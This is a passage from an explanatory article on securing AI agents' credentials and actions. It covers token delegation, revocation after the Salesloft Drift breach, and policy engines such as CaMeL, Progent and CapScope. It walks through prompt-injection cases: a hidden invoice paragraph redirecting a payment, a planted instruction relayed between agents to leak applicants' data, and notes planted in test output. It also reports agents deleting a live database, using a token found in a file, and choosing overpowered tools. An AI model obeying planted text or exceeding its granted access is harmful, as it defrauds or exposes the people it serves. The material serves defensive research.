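Records of the chain don't necessarily affect access decisions either. Token exchange lets a server nest `act` fields so that a token lists the warehouse agent, the matching agent and the finance agent in order, and an investigator can read the whole list afterwards. But under the standard, services should base access decisions on the user, the current agent and the token's other main fields, and treat earlier agents as information only. The standard therefore doesn't require a service to refuse a request when it sees a compromised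 agent earlier in the list.

If an outside logistics company runs the warehouse, its systems have no record of the treasurer's rights. The company has to trust the wholesaler's tokens, and both companies have to mean the same thing by "read delivery notes". When an agent works for several people at once, it isn't clear what *U* should be. Combining everyone's rights could expose one person's data to another, while using only the rights they all share may leave the agent unable to do the job. Booth and colleagues raise a related question that can't be settled with tokens alone, which is whether a user may see a result that an agent has assembled from many sources when combining them makes the result more sensitive.

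The *Transaction Tokens* specification, still under development, addresses part of this problem within a single company. When a request enters the company's systems, a service creates a short-lived signed token recording who started the request and what it is for. Each program passes the token along, and an agent along the way can't change an amount from £3,200 to £32,000 without invalidating the signature. NIST describes the aim as carrying the context of an authorisation through chains of people and agents, so that each passes on less authority than it received.

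### Proving which agent is asking

All of this assumes that the authorisation server can identify the finance agent. If the agent proves its identity with a password stored in a file, the original problem returns.

*Workload identity* lets a running program, called a workload, identify itself without a stored password or other long-lived secret. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for this. Software on the same machine checks facts such as which program is running and under which account, compares them with a register, and gives the program a short-lived signed document that identifies it. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), an emerging standard, builds on such work for programs that operate across several systems.

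But knowing the program's identity does little to predict what its model will do. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model, and checking it at every critical operation. This should detect a replaced model or edited code, but not the hidden paragraph in the invoice, which changes neither.

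Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and using outside tools and data. Booth and colleagues note that MCP mainly uses OAuth to authorise access and follows the draft of a newer version, OAuth 2.1. The 2025 versions of MCP left authorisation optional. A web-based tool that uses authorisation must refuse tokens issued for another service and must not forward the agent's token to another service. If the tool needs data from the bank, it must get its own token for the bank.

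Tools on the user's computer take their credentials from that computer instead, which may mean a long-lived key stored in a file. MCP also lets a tool ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. A tool could use this feature to ask the treasurer for her password, and NIST points out that the protocol warns against using it for sensitive information.

### The allied agencies' more cautious advice

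NIST mostly addresses how to give an agent access safely, while the May 2026 guidance from CISA and its five partner agencies also addresses whether to use an agent at all. Canada's edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), advises organisations to consider other ways of dealing with repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value. For example, the wholesaler might ask regular suppliers to bill once a month and then have far fewer invoices to automate.

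The two approaches conflict over which tasks suit agents. The concept paper's possible uses include agents that take security actions for a company, which hardly fits the agencies' limit of low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive security data raises the risk. The May guidance came from two other US bodies, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than from NIST.

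Narrow tokens could bring the positions closer. An agent that can pay any account is high-risk, while one that can pay only known suppliers what the wholesaler already owes them might qualify as low-risk. But the agencies list risks from excessive privileges, poor configuration, an agent's behaviour, the way its parts fit together and unclear accountability. Better credentials mostly help with privileges and accountability, so an organisation that fully followed NIST's tenets would still need the agencies' advice when deciding what to hand over to an agent.

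### Harm by the right agent within its scope

An agent can have a genuine identity, a valid token and a proper record of its authority, and still do something harmful. The finance agent might pay Harlow £3,200 for boxes that never arrived. The HR agent in ServiceNow's test had legitimate access to the salaries it was persuaded to change. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells identity checks, said at the conference Biometric Update covered that an agent may show a valid login although nobody has verified its specific intent.

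MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for harm from misuse or malfunction, because a technically secure system can still make unsafe decisions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures.

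The word "implicit" matters because a token can contain only limits that somebody has stated. Crane presumably never wrote down that an agent fixing a test environment should leave the live database alone, since any developer would take that for granted, so his agent's deletion would fit the definition. A payment prompted by a forged invoice would fall outside it because an attacker directed the payment.

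The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on how narrow the credential's scope is. A standing key that allows £5,000 per payment to any approved supplier would let the agent send out £2 million in 400 payments. If each invoice had its own single-use token, the agent could pay only for goods the wholesaler had ordered, and only to the suppliers that had sold them. It might still pay too early or for missing goods, but the wholesaler would know whom to ask for the money back. This limit assumes that the agent can't find another way in, and NIST warns that agents with strictly limited access may still exploit weaknesses or pick up forgotten credentials.

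Invoices are an easy case because a purchase order already states the amount, the supplier and the goods. Nobody can write an equally precise token for "find out why the test environment is broken". If the token is too narrow, the coding agent will keep stopping to ask for more access. A token broad enough to let it finish will probably also allow some unwanted actions.

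## Withdrawing access after it has been misused: the Salesloft Drift tokens, 2025

Even a narrow credential may need to be cancelled quickly. In August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce had to do this for hundreds of customers at once. Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. Attackers stole the tokens and used them to copy the records.

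The attackers took the tokens from Drift's cloud account and used ordinary scripts to send their own requests to Salesforce. The agent itself didn't misuse the access, and the attackers didn't trick it with planted text. But the methods for ending a thief's access also work for an agent that has gone wrong.

### From a code repository to customer records

The security firm Mandiant found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing program code, from March to June 2025, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's AWS account and took the tokens.

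The copying began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers counted the records in a customer's Salesforce account, exported large numbers of them and searched the copies for passwords and keys to other systems. They deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived, so customers could still look up what the attackers had read.

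Google's report gives no number of victims. One of its authors, Austin Larsen, told The Record that Google knew of at least 700, while The Hacker News (2025) gave Google's figure as over 700 "potentially impacted organizations". "Potentially impacted" is probably the better wording, since a customer whose token the attackers stole did not necessarily lose data.

### Four weeks of switching things off

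On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token, including refresh tokens, that connected Drift to Salesforce. Google dates the last theft to 18 August, so the revocation may have stopped the attackers or come after they had finished. Salesloft told customers that day to reconnect Drift. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not mention stolen tokens. A customer who read only that notice had little reason to search its logs or change its passwords.

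Salesloft also said at first that the problem affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. By 28 August Google had found that the attackers had stolen tokens for Drift Email too, and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The first revocation hadn't covered these tokens, so Google revoked them separately.

Salesforce had meanwhile gone beyond revoking individual tokens. Its *Security Advisories* record that it disabled the Drift connection on 27 August and every other Salesloft connection the next day. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, which removed the chat agent from customers' websites.

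Users of Salesloft's main sales product were also cut off, although Salesloft had no evidence of an attack on that product. They couldn't import records from Salesforce, their calls and emails no longer appeared there, and their sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. SecurityWeek reported that the connection came back on 7 September, although each customer first had to reconcile the two sets of data with Salesloft's help. Salesloft didn't mark the incident as resolved in its status record, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), until 29 October.

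Several parties could withdraw some of the access, but none could withdraw all of it. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by changing the keys that Drift used to identify itself. It could not cancel API keys that customers had created at other services and pasted into Drift, so it asked those customers to revoke them, one service at a time.

### Four ways to end access

Suppose the wholesaler learns that someone has copied its finance agent's access token. If the token lasts only five minutes, the wholesaler can wait for it to expire, and nobody needs to notify the bank. But waiting won't stop a thief who also has a usable refresh token.

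The bank's payments service could instead check with the issuer at every payment that the token is still valid, which is called *token introspection*. A cancelled token then fails at the next payment. However, an agent that makes 20 payments a minute around the clock would need 28,800 checks a day. The service could make fewer checks by storing each answer for a few minutes, but a cancelled token would keep working in the meantime. The bank also has to decide whether to refuse payments or accept them unchecked when the issuer doesn't reply.

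With a revocation signal, the issuer tells every service that accepts the token to stop doing so. This takes far fewer messages than checking each action, but the issuer needs a complete list of these services. Any service that misses the message will keep accepting the token until it expires.

The wholesaler could also disable the agent's identity, so that the issuer stops giving it new tokens. This is useful when nobody knows which token the thief has. However, a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will still accept the old tokens until they expire, and disabling the identity also stops the agent's legitimate work.

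| Method | Delay | Load | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the token expire | Up to the rest of the token's life | Frequent renewals | Stops if the issuer is down when a token needs renewing |
| Ask the issuer at each use | Almost none, unless services store answers | One check per action | Stops when the issuer is down, unless the service accepts unchecked requests |
| Signal every service | Usually seconds; until expiry if a message goes missing | One message per service | Little, if the signal names only the stolen token |
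| Disable the agent's identity | None for new tokens; existing ones may last until expiry | Very little | All of the agent's work stops |

A company can combine these methods. The wholesaler might have the bank check with the issuer before each payment, because a payment is hard to reverse, but rely on a five-minute expiry for access to delivery notes.

Cutting off access quickly also cuts off some people who have done nothing wrong. Octopus, which makes software for releasing other software, used to email customers when GitHub found one of their Octopus keys in public code. Prior explains in *Automatic API key invalidation coming in 2026* that an attacker could use the key before the customer acted on the email. Octopus therefore decided to cancel such keys automatically from 2026, even though this breaks whatever was using them. Automatic cancellation seems right for a key that anyone can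 read, but less clearly so when the only sign of trouble is an unusual login, which may well be a false alarm.

### How much can happen first

The damage also depends on how long it takes to notice the misuse. If someone using the token performs *r* actions a minute, the owner takes *D* minutes to detect this, and the token works for another *V* minutes, the number of actions *N* is at most:

*N* = *r* × (*D* + *V*)

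If misuse runs at 20 actions a minute and takes 10 minutes to detect, a token that still works for 60 minutes after detection allows up to 20 × (10 + 60) = 1,400 actions. Cutting those 60 minutes to 5 lowers the maximum to 20 × (10 + 5) = 300.

Even if the token stopped working the instant someone noticed the misuse, the attacker would already have had time for 200 actions. Once tokens are short-lived, the owner gains more from detecting misuse faster or lowering the limit on the action rate than from shortening token lifetimes further. A limit of two actions a minute would reduce the 300 actions to 30, but it would also slow the agent's legitimate work.

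Detection was the larger problem in the Drift case. Twelve days passed between the first known theft and the revocation. The real rate of actions isn't public, but at the example's rate of 20 a minute, the attackers could have taken 345,600 actions in that time. A token that stayed valid for an hour after revocation would have allowed only 1,200 more. Shorter-lived access tokens would have helped little if the attackers could renew them.

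The number of actions can also be a poor measure of harm. One of the attackers' queries in Google's report asked for up to 10,000 customer support cases at once. With queries of that size, even 300 actions could return three million records.

### What revocation misses

The formula assumes that the token is the attacker's only way in. The Drift attackers were mainly looking for other credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords that customers had typed into support cases. Cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable these credentials, so Google told customers to search their own records for them and replace any they found.

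A similar problem arises when an agent product stores keys that another company issued. OpenCode, which makes a widely used coding agent, also runs Console, a service that stores a team's AI model keys so that members can share access. On 17 October 2026, OpenCode confirmed a breach from the night before. In an email to users, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, the company blamed "unauthorized access to a legacy system" that it was shutting down. It said 1.4% of Console users were affected.

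Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* explains that deleting a key from Console doesn't cancel it at OpenAI or Anthropic, so a thief can keep using it at the owner's expense. Three users reported unexpected charges of roughly $450, $700 and $1,700. Anthropic revoked the keys it believed the attackers had obtained, and OpenCode said refunds were under way. OpenCode linked the breach to a large *distillation* attack, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another, but has not confirmed that the attackers used the stolen keys for this.

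Safeguard, a security company, advised users to create replacement keys before revoking the old ones, then to test that the old ones no longer worked. That order keeps a team's software running, but it also gives the thief more time. If someone is already spending money with the key, revoking it first is probably better, despite the interruption.

Revocation can miss other agents too. If the wholesaler's finance agent has obtained a separate token for the matching agent, that token may still work after the finance agent's own token is cancelled. To prevent this, the issuer has to record which tokens were obtained from which and cancel them together. Even then, the matching agent may have its own everyday credentials and use them to continue a task that is no longer wanted.

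Jobs that have already started are even harder to stop. Suppose the finance agent gives the bank a batch of payments at 5 p.m. for release at 6. Cancelling the agent's token at 5:30 stops new requests, but the bank will still release the batch unless it checks the agent's authority again at 6. The workflows and guest user that the attackers added to Salesloft's GitHub account posed a similar risk, because changing the password that let the attackers in would not necessarily have removed either.

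Revoking access also does not undo harm already done. Palo Alto Networks, itself a victim, disconnected Drift as soon as it learned of the breach, according to its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025). By then the attackers already had business contact details and basic support records, and the company could only investigate what they had taken.

### Authority that narrows with the evidence

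Most of these methods require someone to decide that access should end. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that software should reduce an agent's authority when the evidence supporting that authority no longer holds, even if nobody has stolen a credential or changed the agent.

The owner first sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Within that ceiling, the system works out what the agent may do now (its *effective authority*) from the owner's policy and from evidence such as test results. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it meets both of these conditions:

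Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

Here *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, and ∧ means "and". The second condition matters because sound evidence can stop being relevant. Shajari's example is a trading agent whose tests assumed a certain range of market conditions. If markets become far more volatile, the test results are still genuine, but they no longer show that the agent can trade safely. The system might then lower the agent's limits, require a person's approval, or allow it only to recommend trades. New evidence can later restore the agent's authority, up to the ceiling.

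Shajari also addresses jobs that are waiting to run. The system keeps a version number, the *authority epoch*, which increases by one whenever the agent's effective authority changes in either direction. Each approval carries the epoch number from when the system granted it. Suppose the system approves and queues an order at epoch 41, but new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit before the order goes out, and the epoch becomes 42. The approval still carries the old number, so the system rejects the order at the last checkpoint before the broker. The order then needs a new approval under the lower limit.

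This works only if the checkpoint controls the final step. In the earlier example, the bank would have to check the number at 6 p.m., because a check in the wholesaler's software at 5 would be too early. Shajari acknowledges that the protection depends on how the receiving system completes an action. If authority changes after the check but before the trade, an outdated order could still go through.

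Shajari tested one trading setup, with a checkpoint on the same machine in front of a simulated broker. The scenarios covered refusing actions by default, reducing and restoring authority as evidence changed, leaving authority alone when a change didn't affect it, and rejecting outdated orders. Shajari claims only that the implementation works in this one domain, not that it prevents harmful behaviour generally. That limit is fair, because tests that a designer writes for a single system mostly show that the code follows the design and can't show that useful evidence would reach a real company in time.

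Salesloft told customers that Drift's genuine requests came only from a known list of internet addresses, so a successful login with a Drift token from any other address was suspect. Some of the attackers' requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A Salesforce customer that accepted Drift's token only from the listed addresses would have blocked those requests on 8 August, before anyone had to detect a theft. But the attackers had also been inside Drift's AWS account, and if they had been able to send requests from there, those requests might have come from listed addresses.

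## Checking each action outside the model: experiments with policy engines

Salesforce's own software would have applied a list of permitted addresses to every request. No such software enforced Crane's safety rules for his coding agent, which the model received as just more text. A rule in a prompt can make an action less likely but not impossible, and other text in the same input can weaken it.

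Besides marking off untrusted text, developers can repeat the user's request after each tool result, or train separate models to detect planted instructions. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested three such detectors in *Progent*, and all three missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. Training the agent's own model seems to help more. In the same paper, planted instructions succeeded in 39.9% of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o and 6.8% of attacks on one running Claude Sonnet 4.

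A policy engine between the agent and its tools limits the model to proposing actions, as long as the agent has no other route to the tools and can't edit the rules.

### One payment, allowed and refused

Suppose the finance agent has read Harlow Packaging's invoice for order 7714, and a forger has added hidden text to the invoice giving a new bank account. The agent may ignore the text or obey it.

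| Step | The agent ignores the hidden text | The agent obeys it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed call | `pay_supplier` | `pay_supplier` |
| Arguments | Harlow; account ending 2286; £3,200; order 7714 | Harlow; account ending 9051; £3,200; order 7714 |
| Rule | Allow if the account matches the supplier record and the amount is no more than the order's unpaid balance | The same |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse, because the account doesn't match |
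| Log entry | Time, agent, treasurer, call, arguments, rule version, "allowed", bank reference | Time, agent, treasurer, call, arguments, rule version, "refused", reason |

The engine takes the account from the supplier record and the balance from the purchase order. After refusing an action, the engine can stop the agent, refer the decision to a person, or return an error so that the agent carries on with its other work. The log entry also shows the wholesaler which invoice somebody should check.

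The engine can give the wrong answer if the rule or the records are wrong. For example, it will allow the payment if the forger has already persuaded someone in the office to change Harlow's account in the supplier record.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before any model reads text that a stranger could have written. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works.

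The first model, the planner, receives only the user's request and trusted information such as descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. The second model reads the untrusted material but has no access to sensitive tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

For Harlow's invoice, the program might fetch the document, ask the second model for the total, look up Harlow's account in the supplier record, and pay if the total is no more than the order. Only the second model reads the hidden paragraph, and that model can't pay anyone. The paragraph might make it return a false total, which could decide whether the program pays or holds the invoice, since the plan includes both branches. But the paragraph can't add a new step, such as creating a supplier.

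Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity*. The agent can take only those paths that the planner laid down from trusted information.

An intact plan can still do harm if the wrong data goes into it. If the planner's program had taken the account number from the invoice, the agent would follow the program exactly and pay the forger. To help prevent this, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may see it, and a policy can refuse a payment if the account number came from anywhere except the supplier record. Part of CaMeL's guarantee comes from its design, and the rest depends on policies that somebody has to write. Neither part ensures that what the second model reports about a document is true.

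Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated settings: a bank account, a Slack workspace, travel bookings, and an office with email, calendars and files. The agent works on ordinary tasks while some of the material its tools return contains an attacker's instructions. Researchers measure the share of user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, and the share of attacks in which it does what the attacker wanted.

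Peters-Gill and colleagues write that CaMeL was far more secure on AgentDojo than filtering tools or marking untrusted text, and that the drop in completed tasks was "comparatively modest". One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL. Shi and colleagues, whose own system competes with CaMeL, object that it makes agents less useful and requires developers to rebuild them. The need to rebuild is hard to dispute, since an agent that plans everything first has to be written differently from one that decides as it goes.

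*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) finds that even CaMeL's restricted version of Python has features that make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. The paper recommends instead a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that are guaranteed to end.

### Instructions passed between agents

CaMeL's guarantee applies to one agent. To test whether it still holds when one agent delegates to others, Peters-Gill et al. built a system of three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. They asked the coordinator to send a colleague called Julie a summary of some job applications. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well.

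The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent emailed the applicants' details to the outside address without any of the three agents breaking its own guarantee.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data. The data never reaches the receiving planner. They tested it with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo, without adding any data policies. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with the extra protection, though the drop was small with the strongest models.

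The job-application test shows that protecting each agent separately is not enough, despite the benchmark's low average of 0.2%. That average is presumably low because few of the benchmark's attacks exploit the handover between agents, which an attacker who knew the system could target.

### Progent's written rules

Progent checks each tool call against written rules without changing the agent's design. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. Progent applies prohibitions first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

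Fixed rules are awkward when an agent discovers what a task requires only as it works. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent needs permission only to find that email. It then reads that the list includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary on Slack, which require more permissions. Following a malicious instruction planted in one of those messages would lead the agent to need more permissions in the same way.

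Progent therefore has a language model draft rules from the user's request and propose changes as the work proceeds. A *solver*, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds, compares the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new rules must not allow anything the old ones didn't, unless the change is approved. The solver can't determine whether a wider permission is sensible, but it prevents one from being added unnoticed.

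With GPT-4o as both agent and rule-writer, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent.

In these tests, the researchers approved every widening of the rules automatically, to imitate a careless user. The tests therefore measured how well the model wrote rules, without the protection of the guarantee. When the researchers kept the first set of rules fixed, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every widening, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were widenings, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to read.

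*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results may lead the model that updates those rules to relax them. Requiring approval for updates helps with the second problem only if the approver notices that the rules are being relaxed.

### CapScope's ceiling on a task

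*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets the maximum permissions for a task before the agent opens any files. A model predicts these permissions from the developer's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary software then checks the prediction and fixes it as the limit for the whole task. Each agent working on the task gets its own share of the permissions within that limit.

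In one example, a developer wants some failing tests fixed. One agent runs the tests and another edits the code. The test output contains a planted note claiming that a signing key has changed, with a request to edit an ordinary source file. A single policy for the whole task has to permit that edit, because the repair involves editing source files. Under CapScope, the agent that reads the note can run tests but can't change any source files.

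Bouras and colleagues ran five small repair tasks, with the planted instruction in five different places and three attempts at each combination. They compared four ways of setting permissions, which made 300 runs in all:

| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of known hazards | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
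| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of hazards made almost no difference because it blocked actions such as reading password files, while the planted actions looked like ordinary maintenance. Under CapScope, the model still tried to carry out the planted action in 34 runs, so the improvement came from the permissions. Agents probably spent much of the extra time retrying after a refusal.

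Seven CapScope repairs failed. In two, the ceiling left out a permission the repair needed. In two more, the test-running agent proposed the right edit, but the edit never reached the agent that could make it. The other three had fixed the bug but ran out of time.

All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace such failures to permissions broader than the subtask needed, or to planted text that influenced how the coordinating agent divided the work. They also warn that an agent allowed to run tests can run any code the tests contain, a risk that a sandbox should handle.

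### Permissions predicted from a description

A company could also work out permissions for each task its staff hand to agents. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) tests this with 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. Each description is labelled with which of 15 permissions the task needs. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100.

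The baseline gave every task all 15 permissions, each weighted by risk. Limiting each task to the permissions its department could use removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%. However, the measure counts the removal of permissions that a task needs as a reduction too, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

The small model denied at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and in 23% when combined with department limits. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, did so in 11%, but it granted unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. No setting met both of the requirements for real use that Noyan had set before the test: wrongful refusals in fewer than 10% of tasks, and a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that at least nine in ten of the permissions granted were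 needed.

A better model might not reduce the remaining excess much. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of it, by weight. If a company has a single permission covering both the canteen menu and the payroll, no model can grant access to the menu without also granting access to the payroll. Noyan recommends splitting the permission by how sensitive the data is.

The four sets of results measure different things:

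| System | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Necessary access refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as tested by Peters-Gill and colleagues | Extended AgentDojo, five models | 12.9% without; 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent; 0.0% with multi-CaMeL | Some loss with multi-CaMeL, smaller with stronger models | — |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% without; 1.0% with | About the same | — |
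| CapScope | 75 runs for each setup, one model | 47 without; 3 with | 72 without; 68 with | Ceiling too low in 2 runs |
| Noyan's predicted permissions | 100 descriptions, no working agent | — | — | 21% of tasks; 23% with department limits |

### Five places to set a limit

Limiting an agent's privileges takes more than choosing which tools it has. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a defence that removed whole tools reduced task completion more than Progent did and stopped fewer attacks, because the same tool can be necessary with one argument and harmful with another.

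| Level | Limit on the finance agent | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | It can pay suppliers but can't create them | Paying the wrong account |
| Call | It can pay once per order, and only after the goods arrive | One payment of the wrong amount |
| Argument | The account and amount must match the records | A payment based on a false record |
| Returned data | Text from an invoice can't supply an account number | A false total within the order's limit |
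| Delegation | The matching agent can read orders but can't pay | A wrong match that the finance agent relies on |

*AgentCap* (2026) combines several of these. In its small tests, an engine that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let through eight calls before the allowance ran out. AgentCap also checked the order of steps and the origin of the data, and it blocked all three malicious calls while letting the intended work finish. It refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. The designers wrote these scenarios to exercise each part, so the results are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed in practice.

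### When agents choose the more powerful tool

An agent may use more privilege than it needs even when no attacker is involved. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, an October 2026 proposal by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Parkinson and colleagues argue that agents have no good way to tell which of their choices carries more authority. For example, a coding assistant that summarises one project's open issues on GitHub needs two read-only tools. A common type of GitHub token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work in every project the user can reach.

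One proposal is to ration an agent's extra permissions with a budget. The agent starts with a small *baseline* of permissions and can temporarily borrow more within an *envelope* that its owner has set. Borrowing uses up the budget, which refills gradually. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use, and it can return permissions early. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the limits, because a model has no built-in incentive to save its budget.

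A *ceiling* rules out dangerous combinations altogether. One such combination is reading untrusted text, holding sensitive data, and being able to change something or send data out. The price rises as the agent approaches it. If φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has, the multiplier is:

*s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 when an agent has one of the three permissions and 3 when it has two. The agent can't get the third, however large its budget. Giving up a permission doesn't reset the count during a session, because the agent may still have the information it read.

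The wholesaler's finance agent reads strangers' invoices, sees bank details and makes payments, so this rule would forbid it. The wholesaler would have to split the job, perhaps between one agent that reads invoices and another that pays from the order records and never sees an invoice. That is probably a better design anyway. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the idea, and they leave open whether agents would respond sensibly to the prices.

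Splitting the job among agents creates a different risk, which Parisel (2026) tries to capture in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. Suppose the warehouse agent can edit delivery notes, the matching agent reads them, and the finance agent pays whatever the matching agent approves. Each agent has modest permissions, yet a false delivery note can lead to a payment. *Least autonomy* means limiting what an agent can bring about through other agents as well as what it can do itself.

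Parisel's method draws an arrow from one agent to another when two conditions hold. The first agent must be able to write something that the second reads, or the two must be able to exchange messages. Their combined permissions must also reach far enough across the company to pass the method's threshold. Messages count in both directions because a reply can carry planted text. The arrows show possible influence, which a company can review before it switches the agents on. Parisel intends the method to complement systems that check tool calls as they happen, such as Progent and MiniScope, and has so far only worked it through on an example.

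### Turning a request into rules

Every engine described here enforces its rules reliably once it has them. The difficult part is turning an instruction such as "clear the overdue invoices by month end" into rules. That instruction leaves open whether the agent may pay a disputed invoice, pay part of one, or add a supplier who is missing from the records, and the treasurer who gave it may not have thought about these cases. CaMeL's planner, Progent's rule-writer, CapScope's predictor and Noyan's classifier are all language models that have to guess the answers, and an engine will enforce their guesses even when they are wrong.

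As with a coding agent's token, the guess can be too narrow or too broad, and tightening the rules reduces one error but increases the other. Noyan's strictest setting removed more excess permissions but wrongly refused something in 27% of tasks.

An attacker can also manipulate the guess. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker has influenced the task description. CapScope reduces this risk by withholding the contents of files until the ceiling is in place, and Progent's first draft uses only the user's request. Both measures rely on the request being trustworthy. If the wholesaler's mailbox software creates a task from each email and copies the subject line into the description, the forger's text becomes part of the request.

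*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) presents a partial solution called IntentCap. A model drafts short-lived permissions, but each source of information can fill in only certain parts of them. For example, an invoice might supply its reference number but never the payment destination. A fixed program checks the draft before the agent acts.

Some requirements can't be translated into rules that a policy engine can enforce. Shajari notes that writing down a requirement as a rule provides no protection if software can't observe whether it is met. "Don't pay a supplier who seems to be in trouble" is reasonable advice to a clerk, but a policy engine could apply it only if "trouble" were defined by data the engine can check.

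As with tokens, invoices are the easy case. One rule can cover all 400 a month, so an accountant can write it carefully, test it on last month's payments and rarely change it. In Shi and colleagues' tests, hand-written rules reduced successful attacks on ASB to zero. When a general assistant gets a different request every ten minutes, a person can't write rules for each one, and this is where companies most want a model to write them.

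### From a benchmark to an office

The systems can't be fairly ranked by their attack rates because the studies used different models, tasks and planted texts. Even without any protection, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time in one study, 39.9% in another and 63% in a third. CapScope's tests used one model on five small bugs, and Progent's main results used an older model.

A low average success rate for attacks is also weak evidence of safety against a determined attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent. Perhaps most would never work and a few would work every time, and an attacker who found one of those could keep using it until somebody changed the rule. An attacker can also try to stay within the rules, for example by steering an agent towards one of several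 permitted choices, such as a particular seller's product. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks of this kind.

Benchmarks also tend to have the engine check every tool, but a company may fail to set it up that way. One way of installing Progent leaves an agent's built-in tools unchecked. At PocketOS, the agent found a token in a file and sent its request straight to the hosting company, so an engine that covered only the agent's official tools would not have checked the request. Surapani and colleagues add that a major gap remains in limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions.

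The wholesaler could learn more from its own invoices. Noyan describes an observe-only mode, in which the engine records what it would have refused but blocks nothing. Running the engine in this mode for a month, alongside the existing payment checks, would show how many genuine suppliers the rule would have left unpaid.

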